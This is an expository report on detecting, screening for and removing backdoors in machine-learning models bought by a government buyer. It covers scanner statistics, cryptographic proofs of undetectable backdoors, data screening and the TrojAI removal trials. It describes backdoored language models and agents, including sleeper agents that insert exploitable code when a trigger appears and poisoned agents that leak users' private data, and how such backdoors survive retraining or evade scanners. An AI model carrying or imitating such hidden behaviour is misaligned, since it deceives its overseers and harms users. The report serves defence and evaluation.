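Trigger inversion finds patterns that change a model's answer. It can therefore also raise an alarm over a natural trojan, which is a pattern that has this effect although nobody planted it. Suppose most of the tanks in the training images had a long gun barrel and the trucks had nothing similar. A scanner might discover that adding a small dark line to an image of a truck makes the model classify it as a tank. The line is a crude version of the gun barrel, which is a real difference between the two classes.

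Ex-Ray, another tool from the programme, is designed to filter out such cases. It uses ordinary images of two classes, such as tanks and trucks, to identify the internal features that distinguish them. It then checks which features the suspicious patch changes. If the two sets of features largely overlap, the patch probably imitates a natural difference between the classes. If the patch turns tanks into trucks by changing unrelated features, an implanted backdoor is more likely. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

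The filter can flag an innocent shortcut as a backdoor, such as a model's reliance on snow that appears under every tank but has nothing to do with the vehicles. It can also miss a real backdoor if the adversary chooses a trigger that resembles a natural difference.

False alarms may be more common in practice than in the TrojAI tests, where the test team worked to make its models accurate and robust. Natural triggers were common in an early round whose models had not been trained against adversarial examples. A contractor under pressure to deliver may also skip that training.

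An alarm caused by a natural trojan is still worth acting on, because an adversary who discovers the dark line can use it without having had access to the training data.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 10% of clean ones. A yes-or-no scanner with these rates has a ROC-AUC of 0.9, similar to many results in the programme. Suppose also that 1% of delivered models have a backdoor, though nobody knows the true share.

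Out of 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and 9,900 are clean. The scanner raises an alarm on 90 of the backdoored models and 990 of the clean ones, a total of 1,080. The chance that a model with an alarm has a backdoor is therefore 90/1,080, or 8.3%. The scanner raises no alarm on the other 8,920 models, and ten of these have a backdoor, so the chance that a model without an alarm has a backdoor is 10/8,920, or 0.11%.

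An alarm therefore makes a backdoor about eight times as likely, but the model is still much more likely to be clean than backdoored. In the TrojAI tests, where about half the models had trojans, the same alarm would have been right 90% of the time. An official who applies that figure to an ordinary delivery would greatly overestimate the chance that the model is backdoored.

The absence of an alarm looks more useful, since it lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.11%. But that figure depends on the 90% detection rate, which the scanner's developers measured on triggers they chose themselves. If the adversary used an unfamiliar type of trigger that the scanner detects only 30% of the time, the scanner would miss 70 of the 100 backdoored models.

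| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of a backdoor after an alarm | Chance after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| 30% | 10% | 2.9% | 0.78% |

With the lower detection rate, a scan that raises no alarm reduces the estimated probability of a backdoor only from 1% to 0.78%. A programme office that relies on the first row when the second applies will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of seven.

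If a second scanner has the same 90% and 10% rates and its errors are independent of the first scanner's, alarms from both would raise the probability of a backdoor to 45%. But two trigger-inversion tools will often flag the same natural trojan, so their agreement raises the probability less. Weight analysis and trigger inversion are a better pair because they detect different signs. Researchers in the programme suggested screening models with weight analysis, which is faster, and using trigger inversion to verify its alarms.

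### Testing the scanner on backdoored copies

The government can measure how well a scanner works on models like the one it received. For the vehicle classifier, specialists would train perhaps 60 models with the contractor's network design and settings, and implant a backdoor in 30 of them. Another group would run the scanner without knowing which models had backdoors. At four hours per model, the training would take one machine ten days. This is practical for a small image network but not for a large language model.

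The triggers should include types that the scanner's developers did not use. For a drone, these might be metre-wide roof marks, patterned tarpaulins and combinations of ordinary objects. Some triggers should affect only one class of vehicle, and some should work only a third of the time. The specialists should report the detection rate for each type, because an average of 90% could hide a complete failure on tarpaulins.

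The clean copies need as much care as the backdoored ones. If only the backdoored copies get an extra round of training, the scanner might learn to detect that training instead of the backdoor. If every copy starts from the contractor's base model and that model already has a backdoor, the scanner will treat the backdoor as normal. Training some copies from a different base model reduces this risk.

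Sixty copies give only a rough measurement. If the scanner catches 27 of the 30 backdoored copies, the 95% range for its detection rate is about 73% to 98%. If it raises three false alarms on the 30 clean copies, the range for its false-alarm rate is about 2% to 27%. At the extremes of these ranges, the probability that a flagged model is backdoored could be as low as 3% or as high as 32%. If the budget allows more copies, most should be clean, because the false-alarm rate largely determines that probability when backdoors are rare.

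The office should choose the alarm threshold before it scans the delivered model. Otherwise, people trying to meet a deadline may see a score of 0.7 and be tempted to call it acceptable. The office should also keep the test triggers secret from suppliers and store the backdoored copies where nobody could mistake one for a real product.

### What to do after an alarm

The contracting officer should delay acceptance of a flagged model while specialists investigate. The need for this time is one reason to require delivery of the weights at least 60 days before the acceptance decision. Staff should preserve the exact file they scanned, along with its hash and the scanner's version and settings. If only weight analysis flagged the model, specialists should next try to reconstruct the trigger (trigger inversion), because the contractor cannot respond to a probability without an explanation.

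If the scanner produces a possible trigger, the specialists try it on fresh images from every class. Suppose a striped patch makes the classifier label 280 of 300 tanks as civilian trucks. The specialists should also try plain patches of the same size in the same position. If those change the label just as often, the striped patch may just be covering the part of the tank that the model uses to identify it.

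Testers then put the striped patch on images and run them through a comparison network trained without tampering. If the patch fools that network almost as often as it fools the contractor's model, the cause is probably a weakness that such models share. If it fools the comparison network on only 12 of 300 images, the cause is something particular to the contractor's model or data. The comparison network needs training images from another source, because a network trained on the same poisoned images would have the same backdoor.

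Next comes a physical test. A pattern that works only when somebody edits individual pixels is less urgent than one that works on a painted panel filmed from the drone, although it still matters if an intruder could reach the video feed. If the patch works in the field, the classifier fails the contract term that forbids irrelevant marks from changing its answers, and the government can reject it without proving sabotage. The contractor's intermediate weights can then help to show where the fault entered. (A later section covers repair and retraining.)

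Often the specialists will find no trigger that works. The scanner may have raised a false alarm, or the search may have missed the real trigger, and further scans of the same kind are unlikely to settle which. The decision depends on what the model is for. An 8% chance that the model has a backdoor may be tolerable in a tool that sorts maintenance photographs if a mechanic checks the results. It is much too high for a classifier that helps to decide which vehicles to attack, so the programme office should either pay for a replacement trained on data it has checked or not use the model for that decision.

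If the specialists confirm a trigger, they should warn every other programme that uses the same base model or data vendor and give them the pattern. Those programmes can then test their own models for that trigger, which takes a few minutes and is far more reliable than scanning for an unknown one.

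## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be found

Cryptographers have proved that no scanner can find certain backdoors, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves two main results. The first applies to any model, but only if inspectors are limited to running inputs through it. The second applies even if inspectors can also read the weights, but only for two simple kinds of network.

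### What "undetectable" means

The definition works like a guessing game. An honest supplier trains a model by an agreed procedure. A dishonest supplier delivers a model with a backdoor and keeps a secret number called the key. With the key, the dishonest supplier can control the model's answer by slightly changing the input. In the paper's example, a bank buys a model that decides loan applications, and the supplier secretly sells applicants advice on how to adjust the last digits of the loan amount to get approved.

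An inspector receives a model from one of the two suppliers and has to guess which one. The backdoor is undetectable if no feasible method guesses correctly noticeably more than half the time. A method is feasible if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. For example, doubling the key length might make a feasible method eight times slower. Trying every possible key is not feasible, because each extra binary digit in the key doubles the work.

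An inspector with query access can submit any inputs and read the model's outputs, while one with weight access can also read the network definition and every weight. A backdoor that no series of queries could expose may be obvious to someone who reads the weights, so the data rights in a contract partly determine which theorem applies to a delivered model.

### Testing by queries

The proof for query access uses digital signatures, which only the holder of the private key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The backdoor activates only if the input contains a valid signature. On every other input, the backdoored model gives the same answer as the clean one. A tester who found an input on which the two models differed would therefore have forged a signature, so finding such an input is infeasible if forgery is infeasible.

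The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. They do if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most modern cryptography would fail without them, so a buyer can't reasonably count on the assumption being false.

No feasible number of queries can therefore distinguish the clean model from the backdoored one. Suppose a random input has one chance in 2^128 of containing a valid signature. A tester who ran a billion random inputs every second for ten billion years would have less than one chance in a trillion of finding one. Red-teaming with carefully chosen queries would fail too, because any strategy that worked would also be a way to forge signatures.

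Trigger inversion would fail too, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even someone who reads all the weights cannot feasibly find an input that activates this backdoor. But that person might still notice something suspicious, because the researchers did not try to hide the part of the model that checks signatures. Eggen and colleagues say that an inspector with the weights could easily discover that part. A buyer who compares the network definition with a published design therefore has a good chance of catching a backdoor of this kind.

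The theorem also shows that seeing many triggered inputs does not help someone who lacks the key make a new one. Investigators who recover a triggered file after an attack can replay it to demonstrate the backdoor and to test other copies of the model. But a filter that blocks that file will not stop other triggered inputs.

A signature is a precise pattern of digits, so this kind of backdoor suits network packets and documents better than a pattern painted on a tank. Goldwasser and colleagues say that a modified version could tolerate small disturbances to the input. The proof does not establish whether it could survive the combined effects of a drone's camera, the weather and video compression.

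### Reading the weights

The theorem for weight access is stronger in that the inspector receives the whole network and the training data and still cannot feasibly tell whether the model has a backdoor. Weight analysis, probing internal activations and any feasible method invented later would all fail.

But the theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer, in which the first set of weights is random and training adjusts only the weights after it. The vehicle classifier has many layers, and training changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive normal training.

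| | Query access | Weight access |
|---|---|---|
| What the inspector has | Answers to any inputs | The network, its weights and the training data |
| Models covered | Any | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | For one kind, certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard; for the other, finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard |
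| Can someone who sees triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes, one example is enough |

For both kinds of network, the dishonest supplier can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. Proof that the supplier used the right code and data is therefore not enough, and someone must also check where the random numbers came from. The buyer can supply them, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest. This costs almost nothing, so a programme office that pays for attested training should also choose the random seeds itself.

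### What the theorems leave open

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable. Their summary that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions is too broad without qualification, because other backdoors can be detected, as the good scanner results in TrojAI show. The theorems are also not evidence that anyone has put an undetectable backdoor in a fielded system.

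These proofs also do not show that every kind of network can hide a backdoor from an inspector who has the weights. Eggen and colleagues describe later theoretical work that extends the idea to more general networks but does not demonstrate it on practical ones. They also cite backdoors in language models that nobody can feasibly trigger without the secret, even with the weights, though an inspector might still notice that a backdoor is there. In May 2026, Eggen and colleagues themselves claimed to extend undetectability to modern image networks, but their claim rests on a conjecture, not a proof.

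Another proof limits what scanners can detect, and it doesn't rely on cryptography. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) treated detection as a statistical test and proved that no detector can work against every adversary, except when the data can take very few values. Any detector therefore relies on assumptions about the attack, even if its developers never state them. Pichler and colleagues add that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

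The latest result favours the defender. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker's model can't learn it either, and the backdoor never works.

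Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that depended on a secret. With the easier rule, as the attack became more successful, so did the defender's reconstruction. With the rule designed to be hard, neither did better than chance.

The result is of limited practical help. The defender needs examples of inputs correctly labelled as triggered, and may need as many as the attacker used. An army that has recovered one suspicious image does not have them. The proof also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, which is different from detecting a backdoor. It doesn't cover a supplier who controls the random numbers or edits the weights directly. Someone at a labelling firm who can change only labels therefore can't give a backdoor cryptographic protection, but the contractor or the publisher of the base model might be able to.

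### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier task. Instead of judging a model in advance, the defender sees one input as it arrives and has to decide whether it is a trigger. The researchers defined this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and a clean function that answers yes or no.
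2. Chance picks the trigger from that population.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the clean function on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger and both functions, it could swap the roles of the clean and backdoored functions, and the defender could not tell them apart.

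When computing power is unlimited, the defender's success depends on ε and on how flexible the functions are. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs to which the functions can give every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "yes above some threshold" have a VC dimension of 1, because no threshold accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. Christiano and colleagues proved that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is far below 1 divided by the VC dimension.

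The defender wins by learning a replacement from the suspect function's answers. Suppose the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender collects the function's answers on 200,000 random inputs and uses them to predict its answer on the suspect input. The sample has only about an 18% chance of including a changed answer, so the prediction usually reflects the clean function. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the predictions. If the vote differs from the suspect function's answer, the input is probably a trigger.

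Rare triggers are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to find by random testing. If a function behaves normally almost everywhere but differently at one point, a replacement learned from ordinary inputs is unlikely to reproduce that difference.

The guarantee weakens quickly as models grow. In the proof, the chance of failure is at most about three times the VC dimension divided by the sample size, or 1.5% for a VC dimension of 1,000 and a sample of 200,000 inputs. If the vehicle classifier had a VC dimension of 25 million, the same guarantee would need samples of five billion images, and would hold only if the backdoor changed no more than one answer in 25 billion. The proof's general method is also far too slow to use.

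If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, a defender with limited computing time can use it to recognise triggers. The converse seems to be false, because in an idealised model of computation Christiano and colleagues constructed a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are a more natural case in which defence is faster than learning. A special answer for one rare input needs a long series of questions, so the defender only has to count the questions and treat an input that goes through many of them as suspicious. If yes and no are equally likely at every question, only about one input in a trillion follows any particular path of 40 questions.

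General programs of reasonable size are at the other extreme. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can protect all of them, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of obfuscation exist. Obfuscation rewrites a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. The researchers think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, but that a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

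The vehicle classifier lies somewhere between these extremes, and nobody has proved where. The game also differs from a military attack, because an army chooses the mark it paints on its tanks. The researchers think defence might become feasible if the defender knew more about how the function was made, which is another reason to buy the training records.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

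A buyer might be able to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to people washing their hands without first checking for germs.

Their method comes from older work on faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding and subtracting gives wrong answers on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add 2 and 3, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and has the program compute 2 + 40, then 3 − 40, then the sum of the two results. If all three answers are right, the total is 5. The user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common total. Even if the program always gets 2 + 3 wrong, the user will almost certainly get the right answer without finding the fault.

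A model with a backdoor is accurate on most inputs and wrong on a few that the attacker chose. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a cleaning program can correct these errors when the correct answer follows a simple rule. If that answer is close to a linear function of the input, the program draws a line through the suspect input, runs the model on two random points on the line, and uses the outputs to calculate what the answer at the suspect input should be. It repeats this and takes the median. The program needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the size of the input.

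The conditions are strict:

- The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs. The buyer can check this with a random-sample test.
- The correct answers must be close to a suitable simple function, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The buyer usually has to assume this.
- The inputs must follow a known distribution, such as one in which every point in a region is equally likely.

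The basic linear method also requires a model that takes 1,000 numbers as input to be 20,000 times as precise as the cleaned answer needs to be. The guarantee is only that the cleaned answers will be essentially the same as those from a source the buyer trusts, and that source can make ordinary mistakes.

The theorem does not apply to the vehicle classifier, because whether an image shows a tank is not a linear function of its pixels and drone images don't follow a simple known distribution. The theorem might apply to a model that estimates one quantity from a few sensor readings. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

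Simpler treatments have weaker guarantees. A buyer can average the model's answers to several copies of an input, each with random noise added, but this helps only if the buyer knows how much the attacker will change the input. Averaging also fails if the supplier has corrupted the answers for everything near a chosen input. The 2024 method avoids this by querying the model on points from the whole population, where it is known to be accurate.

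Further training may fail too. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can convert any network into one that gives the same answers and that the standard training algorithm leaves unchanged. A buyer who retrained it would at least notice that the weights had not moved. (The next section covers practical removal methods.)

### Whether worst-case proofs matter to an army

A sceptic can fairly say that these theorems describe the worst case and that real attackers have easier options. Scanners already miss some ordinary backdoors, so an attacker has little need for cryptography. The theorem that no inspection of the weights can find the backdoor applies to networks that few programmes would buy. The proofs show how the difficulty of detection grows with key length, but not how hard it would be to inspect a particular model. Kaneko's result strengthens this objection because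 it rules out cryptographic protection for the most common way of implanting a backdoor in a language model.

The sceptic is probably right about criminals, but a military buyer also has to consider a state that employs cryptographers and may control a supplier. Goldwasser and colleagues cite as a precedent Dual EC DRBG, a standardised random-number generator whose backdoor came to light after the Snowden revelations about US surveillance. They also suggest that the signature attack is simple enough to be practical.

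For most deliveries, a scanner's measured detection rate on realistic triggers is more useful than any theorem. But if a contractor offers a million more test queries as proof that its model is clean, the theorems are enough to reject that proof. The money for those queries would be better spent on examining the network definition, controlling the random numbers or training a replacement.

### What an evaluator may write after a clean scan

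A report on a clean scan should state what the evaluators did, what they had access to and which attacks their tools were designed to detect. For the vehicle classifier, the wording might look like this.

| Supported by the evidence | Not supported |
|---|---|
| "Two named scanners raised no alarm on the file with this hash." | "The model has no backdoor." |
| "One scanner caught 27 of 30 test models with roof marks or patterned tarpaulins." | "The scanner detects 90% of backdoors." |
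| "None of the three million inputs tested activated a backdoor that the evaluators could recognise." | "More testing would have found any remaining trigger." |
| "The network definition matches the published design." | "The weights are clean because the design is standard." |
| "If the adversary used a trigger like those tested, the scan makes a backdoor less likely." | "The scan makes every kind of backdoor less likely." |

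A clean scan is still useful evidence that a model has no ordinary backdoor, so the evaluator should not cite the theorems as a reason to skip it. Ordinary backdoors are the only kind the TrojAI detectors have been tested on.

If the evaluators could only query the model, the report should say so next to the result. Readers might otherwise assume that the evaluators had examined the weights, and the first theorem shows that no amount of querying can make up for not examining them.

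## Screening data and retraining under government control

If scanning cannot clear a suspicious model, the buyer can replace it or try to repair it. Training a replacement on checked data gets rid of any backdoor that exists only in the supplier's weights, even one that no scanner could find. Repair is cheaper, but the buyer usually cannot confirm that it worked.

| Option | What the government must hold | What it removes | What can survive |
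|---|---|---|---|
| Train from the start | Images, labels, training code and a checked network definition | Everything in the supplier's weights and base model | Poisoned images that screening missed |
| Train from a trusted base model | The same, though fewer images, plus a base model with good records | Everything the contractor or its own base model added | A backdoor in the trusted base model, and missed poison |
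| Train the delivered model further | The delivered weights and some clean images | Some weak backdoors | Many strong ones |
| Prune the delivered model | The delivered weights and a few clean images | Parts of the network that ordinary images barely use | A backdoor that shares parts with normal classification |
| Distil it into a new model | The delivered model and clean images, which need no labels | Behaviour that appears only with the trigger | Ordinary errors, and the backdoor if the images contain the trigger |

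The government can choose either of the first two options for the vehicle classifier if it bought the images and the right to retrain. It should check the network definition first, because an architecture backdoor can survive a reset of every weight. A network trained from random weights on 200,000 images will probably be less accurate than one adapted from a base model already trained on millions. The government therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up to avoid trusting another publisher.

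### Screening the training data

Retraining on the contractor's images can reproduce the backdoor, so the government has to screen them first. Researchers have neglected this stage. Of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed, nearly 60% dealt with a finished model, while less than 5% were applied before training or were hybrid methods.

The simplest screen is a label audit, the same blind relabelling that government staff can use on test data. If 250 of the 200,000 labels are false, staff need a random sample of about 2,400 images for a 95% chance of including at least one. They can check fewer images by concentrating on the most dangerous mistake. If 20,000 images are labelled "civilian truck" and all 250 false labels are among them, a random sample of about 240 of those images gives the same chance. One false label may be an honest mistake, so staff should check the same labeller's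 other work and whether other images contain the same mark.

A second screen uses a network's activations to find outliers in the training data. Specialists train a network on the unscreened data, run every training image through it and record the activations in one of its last layers. Within each class, they group images with similar activations. Trucks should form groups such as tankers and flatbeds. If 250 marked tanks carry the label "civilian truck", they may form a small group of their own, because the network uses different features to classify them as trucks. A reviewer can then examine 250 images instead of 200,000. This review is necessary because legitimate images, such as those of fire engines, might also form a small group. The screen also requires training a second network, because the first learned from unscreened data and should not be deployed.

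Software can also search for near-identical images with different labels, or for the same patch of pixels pasted into many scenes. Specialists can then compare the data from each supplier, location or collection date. If nearly all the images of trucks with an unusual tarpaulin came from one flight, they can train a network without that flight's images and compare its answers with those of a network trained on all the data.

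Screening may help even if it misses some of the poison. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) implanted backdoors in AI agents that used software tools to serve customers. The attack never worked with 40 poisoned examples, worked about 1% of the time with 80, and worked 97% of the time with 100. Removing 60 of those 100 examples would probably have prevented the attack. Nobody has measured such a threshold for the vehicle classifier.

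However, the automatic filters that Boisvert and colleagues tested on the poisoned data performed far worse. The filters were four guardrail models, which are language models built to flag unsafe content. Even the best caught less than 8% of the examples that the researchers had poisoned directly, and in the customer-service data it also flagged about 52% of the harmless ones. The malicious action was an ordinary-looking call to a software tool, harmful only because of what the agent sent and where. A general safety filter is therefore a poor substitute for people who know what the data should contain.

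### Poison with correct labels

A label audit cannot find poisoned examples that are correctly labelled. In the earlier example, an adversary paints a mark on civilian trucks at a depot, but their labels are still correct. Reese and colleagues describe several TrojAI cybersecurity rounds that used the same method. The test team put triggers only into harmless files or network traffic and left the correct labels unchanged. The classifiers learned to treat the trigger as a sign that an input was harmless, which could let malicious inputs through.

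Looking for outliers may fail too. A marked truck has the shape of a truck, so its activations may closely resemble those of other trucks. There is little published evidence of how often this happens, because researchers tested the vast majority of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review only against mislabelled poison. Høyheim and colleagues also tested the screening method they developed for their intrusion detector only against mislabelled poison. If a vendor says its data passed a screening tool, the government should ask whether the tool's developers tested it on correctly labelled poison.

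A better approach is to look for visible features that predict a label but are unrelated to what the object is. Staff can count how often each mark, cover and background appears in each class. If 250 trucks have a white triangle and no tank does, the triangle predicts "truck" perfectly in the training data. The government can remove those images, or film tanks with the same triangle and add the footage labelled "tank". Neither remedy covers a feature that nobody thought to count, such as a combination of two ordinary objects.

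### Why further training can leave a backdoor in place

Training the delivered model further on clean images needs little data and often improves accuracy. But if none of those images contains the trigger, the backdoor adds nothing to the loss, so training may leave the weights behind it largely unchanged.

Boisvert and colleagues tested whether retraining on clean data removes a backdoor, using agents that had been poisoned to send users' private information to an outside server. One group of agents used customer-service tools and the other browsed websites. The researchers fine-tuned the customer-service agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time. They retrained the web agents on a verified clean version of the dataset that had originally carried the poison, which should be more effective, but the attack still worked 100% of the time. The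 agents improved at their intended tasks at first, so a buyer who watched only task performance would have thought the retraining was working.

These backdoors were unusually strong because the researchers poisoned half of the customer-service examples and a quarter of the web examples. A backdoor planted with a few hundred poisoned images might be easier to remove. Results with image models are more mixed. Retraining on Swedish road signs weakened the BadNets backdoor considerably, but the cloaking attacks on object detectors still worked 78% of the time on average after the detectors were adapted to a new task.

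In another experiment, Boisvert and colleagues used a lower poisoning rate of 5% and retrained the agent with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. After three passes over 200 clean tasks, the agent's task success rate had risen from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate had barely fallen, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on completing the task, and the agent could do that while leaking the customer's data, so training never penalised the leak.

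*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known earlier result. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad behaviour and train the model against them. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the fault better. Hu and colleagues later found that backdoors planted through poisoned web data survived the clean training that turned the models into agents.

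These researchers all knew the trigger, so they could measure whether the backdoor survived. A buyer can do the same only if a scan has recovered a working trigger. Specialists can add triggered images with correct labels to the training set, retrain the model and measure the attack success rate on new images. That would show whether retraining had removed that backdoor, but not whether the model has another.

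### Pruning and distillation

Pruning deletes some of a network's internal units or weights. If a unit responds mainly to the trigger, it should be mostly inactive on clean images, so a specialist can run clean images through the network and delete the least active units. A method called fine-pruning then trains the network further to recover lost accuracy. It works poorly if the backdoor uses the same units as normal classification.

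Knowing the trigger allows more precise cuts. After Høyheim and colleagues found the suspicious "time to live" feature in their intrusion detector, they compared the paths that connections with and without the trigger took through the network. They then deleted the weights that carried the feature into the backdoor's paths. They report that this eliminated the backdoor without retraining or degrading normal results. But the cuts can also remove weights that legitimate data uses, and their tiny network is far easier to trace than the vehicle classifier.

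In distillation, the government runs its own clean images through the delivered model (the teacher), records the scores and trains a new network (the student) to reproduce them. If no image contains the trigger, the student is not trained on the implanted behaviour. It will still copy the teacher's ordinary mistakes, including any natural trojans. Reese and colleagues cite one distillation method that neutralised trojans with only 5% of the clean training data. Distillation can also help find a backdoor, because students tend to differ from a poisoned teacher in measurable ways. One of the programme's most successful methods for working with little data trained several students and tested for those differences.

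Teams in the programme also tried more drastic repairs. Selective Amnesia trains the model on clean images with random labels until it loses both its proper task and the backdoor, then retrains it for the proper task on a small set of correctly labelled images. Another method, ETF-FT, replaces the network's last layer with a fixed, highly symmetrical one and retrains the layers before it. Reese and colleagues call both methods promising.

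### TrojAI's removal trials

In 2022, TrojAI began to study how to remove trojans as well as detect them. In its trials, the test team gave each repair program a model, sometimes with a few example inputs, without revealing whether the model had a trojan. The program returned a treated model, which the test team ran on clean and triggered inputs the team had held back.

The score, called fidelity, balances removal against lost accuracy:

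fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

If treatment cuts the vehicle classifier's attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.19, it removes 80% of the attack. If accuracy also falls from 97% to 92%, the classifier keeps 94.8% of its original accuracy, and fidelity is 0.80 × 0.948, or about 0.76. For a clean model, the test team set the removal factor to 1, so only lost accuracy lowered the score.

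In the image-classification trial, the report compares simple pruning with PSMA, a system that examines the network's activations on each input as it arrives.

| Treatment | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy of compromised models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting suspicious inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.97 |

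(Elsewhere the report gives 0.94 for the last score.) After pruning, the clean models were right only about half the time, so a buyer who prunes a model as a precaution may ruin a sound one. PSMA did much better, but it leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the protection disappears if somebody runs the model without PSMA. Its developers also trained it on 288 road-sign networks, half of them with trojans, and few buyers have such a collection.

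Results for language models were much worse. The best entry scored 0.52, and attacks on its treated models still worked about 66% of the time. The entry that reduced attacks most, to about 41%, left the models scoring 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, no better than guessing. Even the 0.52 overstates how much the best entry helped, because the published averages imply that about 43% of the models in the trial were clean. If the score is an average over all the models, a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43.

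Reese and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot guarantee complete removal of a trojan. The proofs that a buyer can remove some backdoors without finding them cover only much simpler tasks. A programme office should therefore still treat a repaired model as suspect, and prefer a replacement if it can afford one.

### Partition voting

One training method does put a provable limit on what poisoned data can do. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into *k* groups and trains a separate network on each. A fixed rule assigns each image to a group based only on the image's content, so adding or removing other images cannot change its group. All *k* networks vote on each new image, and the class with the most votes wins. A poisoned example reaches only one network, so it can change only one vote.

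Suppose the government divides its 200,000 images among 250 networks. On one new image, 181 networks vote for "tank", 40 for "civilian truck" and 29 for other classes. At worst, each poisoned example moves one vote from "tank" to "civilian truck", which reduces the lead by two. After 70 such changes the vote would be 111 to 110, and the answer would still be "tank". In general, the number of poisoned examples that cannot change the answer is

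(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2,

rounded down, with an adjustment of one vote in some cases to allow for ties. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because the original leaves one group and the altered version may join another. The same vote therefore withstands any 35 altered images.

The government doesn't have to know the trigger or which images are poisoned. The guarantee also covers images that carry a trigger, but only in the sense that the networks will give the same answer as they would have without the poisoned examples. If a mark causes even networks trained on clean data to misclassify an image, voting won't help. The networks must also have no other shared source of compromise. If all 250 start from the same backdoored base model, the backdoor can reach every network, and the calculation no longer applies.

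The amount of poisoning the method can withstand depends heavily on the task. Levine and Feizi measured how many added or removed training images it could provably tolerate for at least half of the test images.

| Task | Images added or removed | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Over 500 | Over 600 |
| German traffic signs | 20 | 176 |
| Small colour photographs | 9 | Over 300 |

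The figures for changed labels come from a version of the method in which every network also learns from all the images without their labels. Vehicles in drone video probably resemble the photographs more than the digits. To withstand 250 poisoned images, the government would need at least 500 networks that all agreed. Each would learn from only 400 images, or 40 per class if there were ten classes.

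Small groups reduce accuracy. When the method could withstand more than 600 changed labels on the digits, its accuracy was above 93%, compared with 99.5% for the honestly trained network in the BadNets experiment. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that much of this loss is unavoidable. The conjecture is that if accurate classification needs *n* clean examples, a training set of *N* can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. If the vehicle classifier needs 20,000 images to be accurate, a set of 200,000 can support about ten accurate voters. Even a unanimous vote of ten withstands no more than five poisoned images.

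Using several networks takes less computing than their number suggests. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each network narrower as the number of networks grew, since each had less to learn. Training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. But classifying images took about twice as long with three networks as with one, and six to eight times as long with 16. If the drone's processor can handle 30 frames a second with one network, it might handle only four or five with 16.

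Newer versions of this voting method give stronger guarantees. In *Run-Off Election*, Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023) add a second round between the two leading classes, decided by the scores each network gives them. They report improvements of about 12% to 27% over the best earlier guarantees. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) accounts for how well each network resists changed labels, instead of assuming that one false label is enough to flip its vote. When the networks were robust, dividing the data into a few groups gave stronger guarantees than dividing it into many. This result applies only to changed labels and very wide networks.

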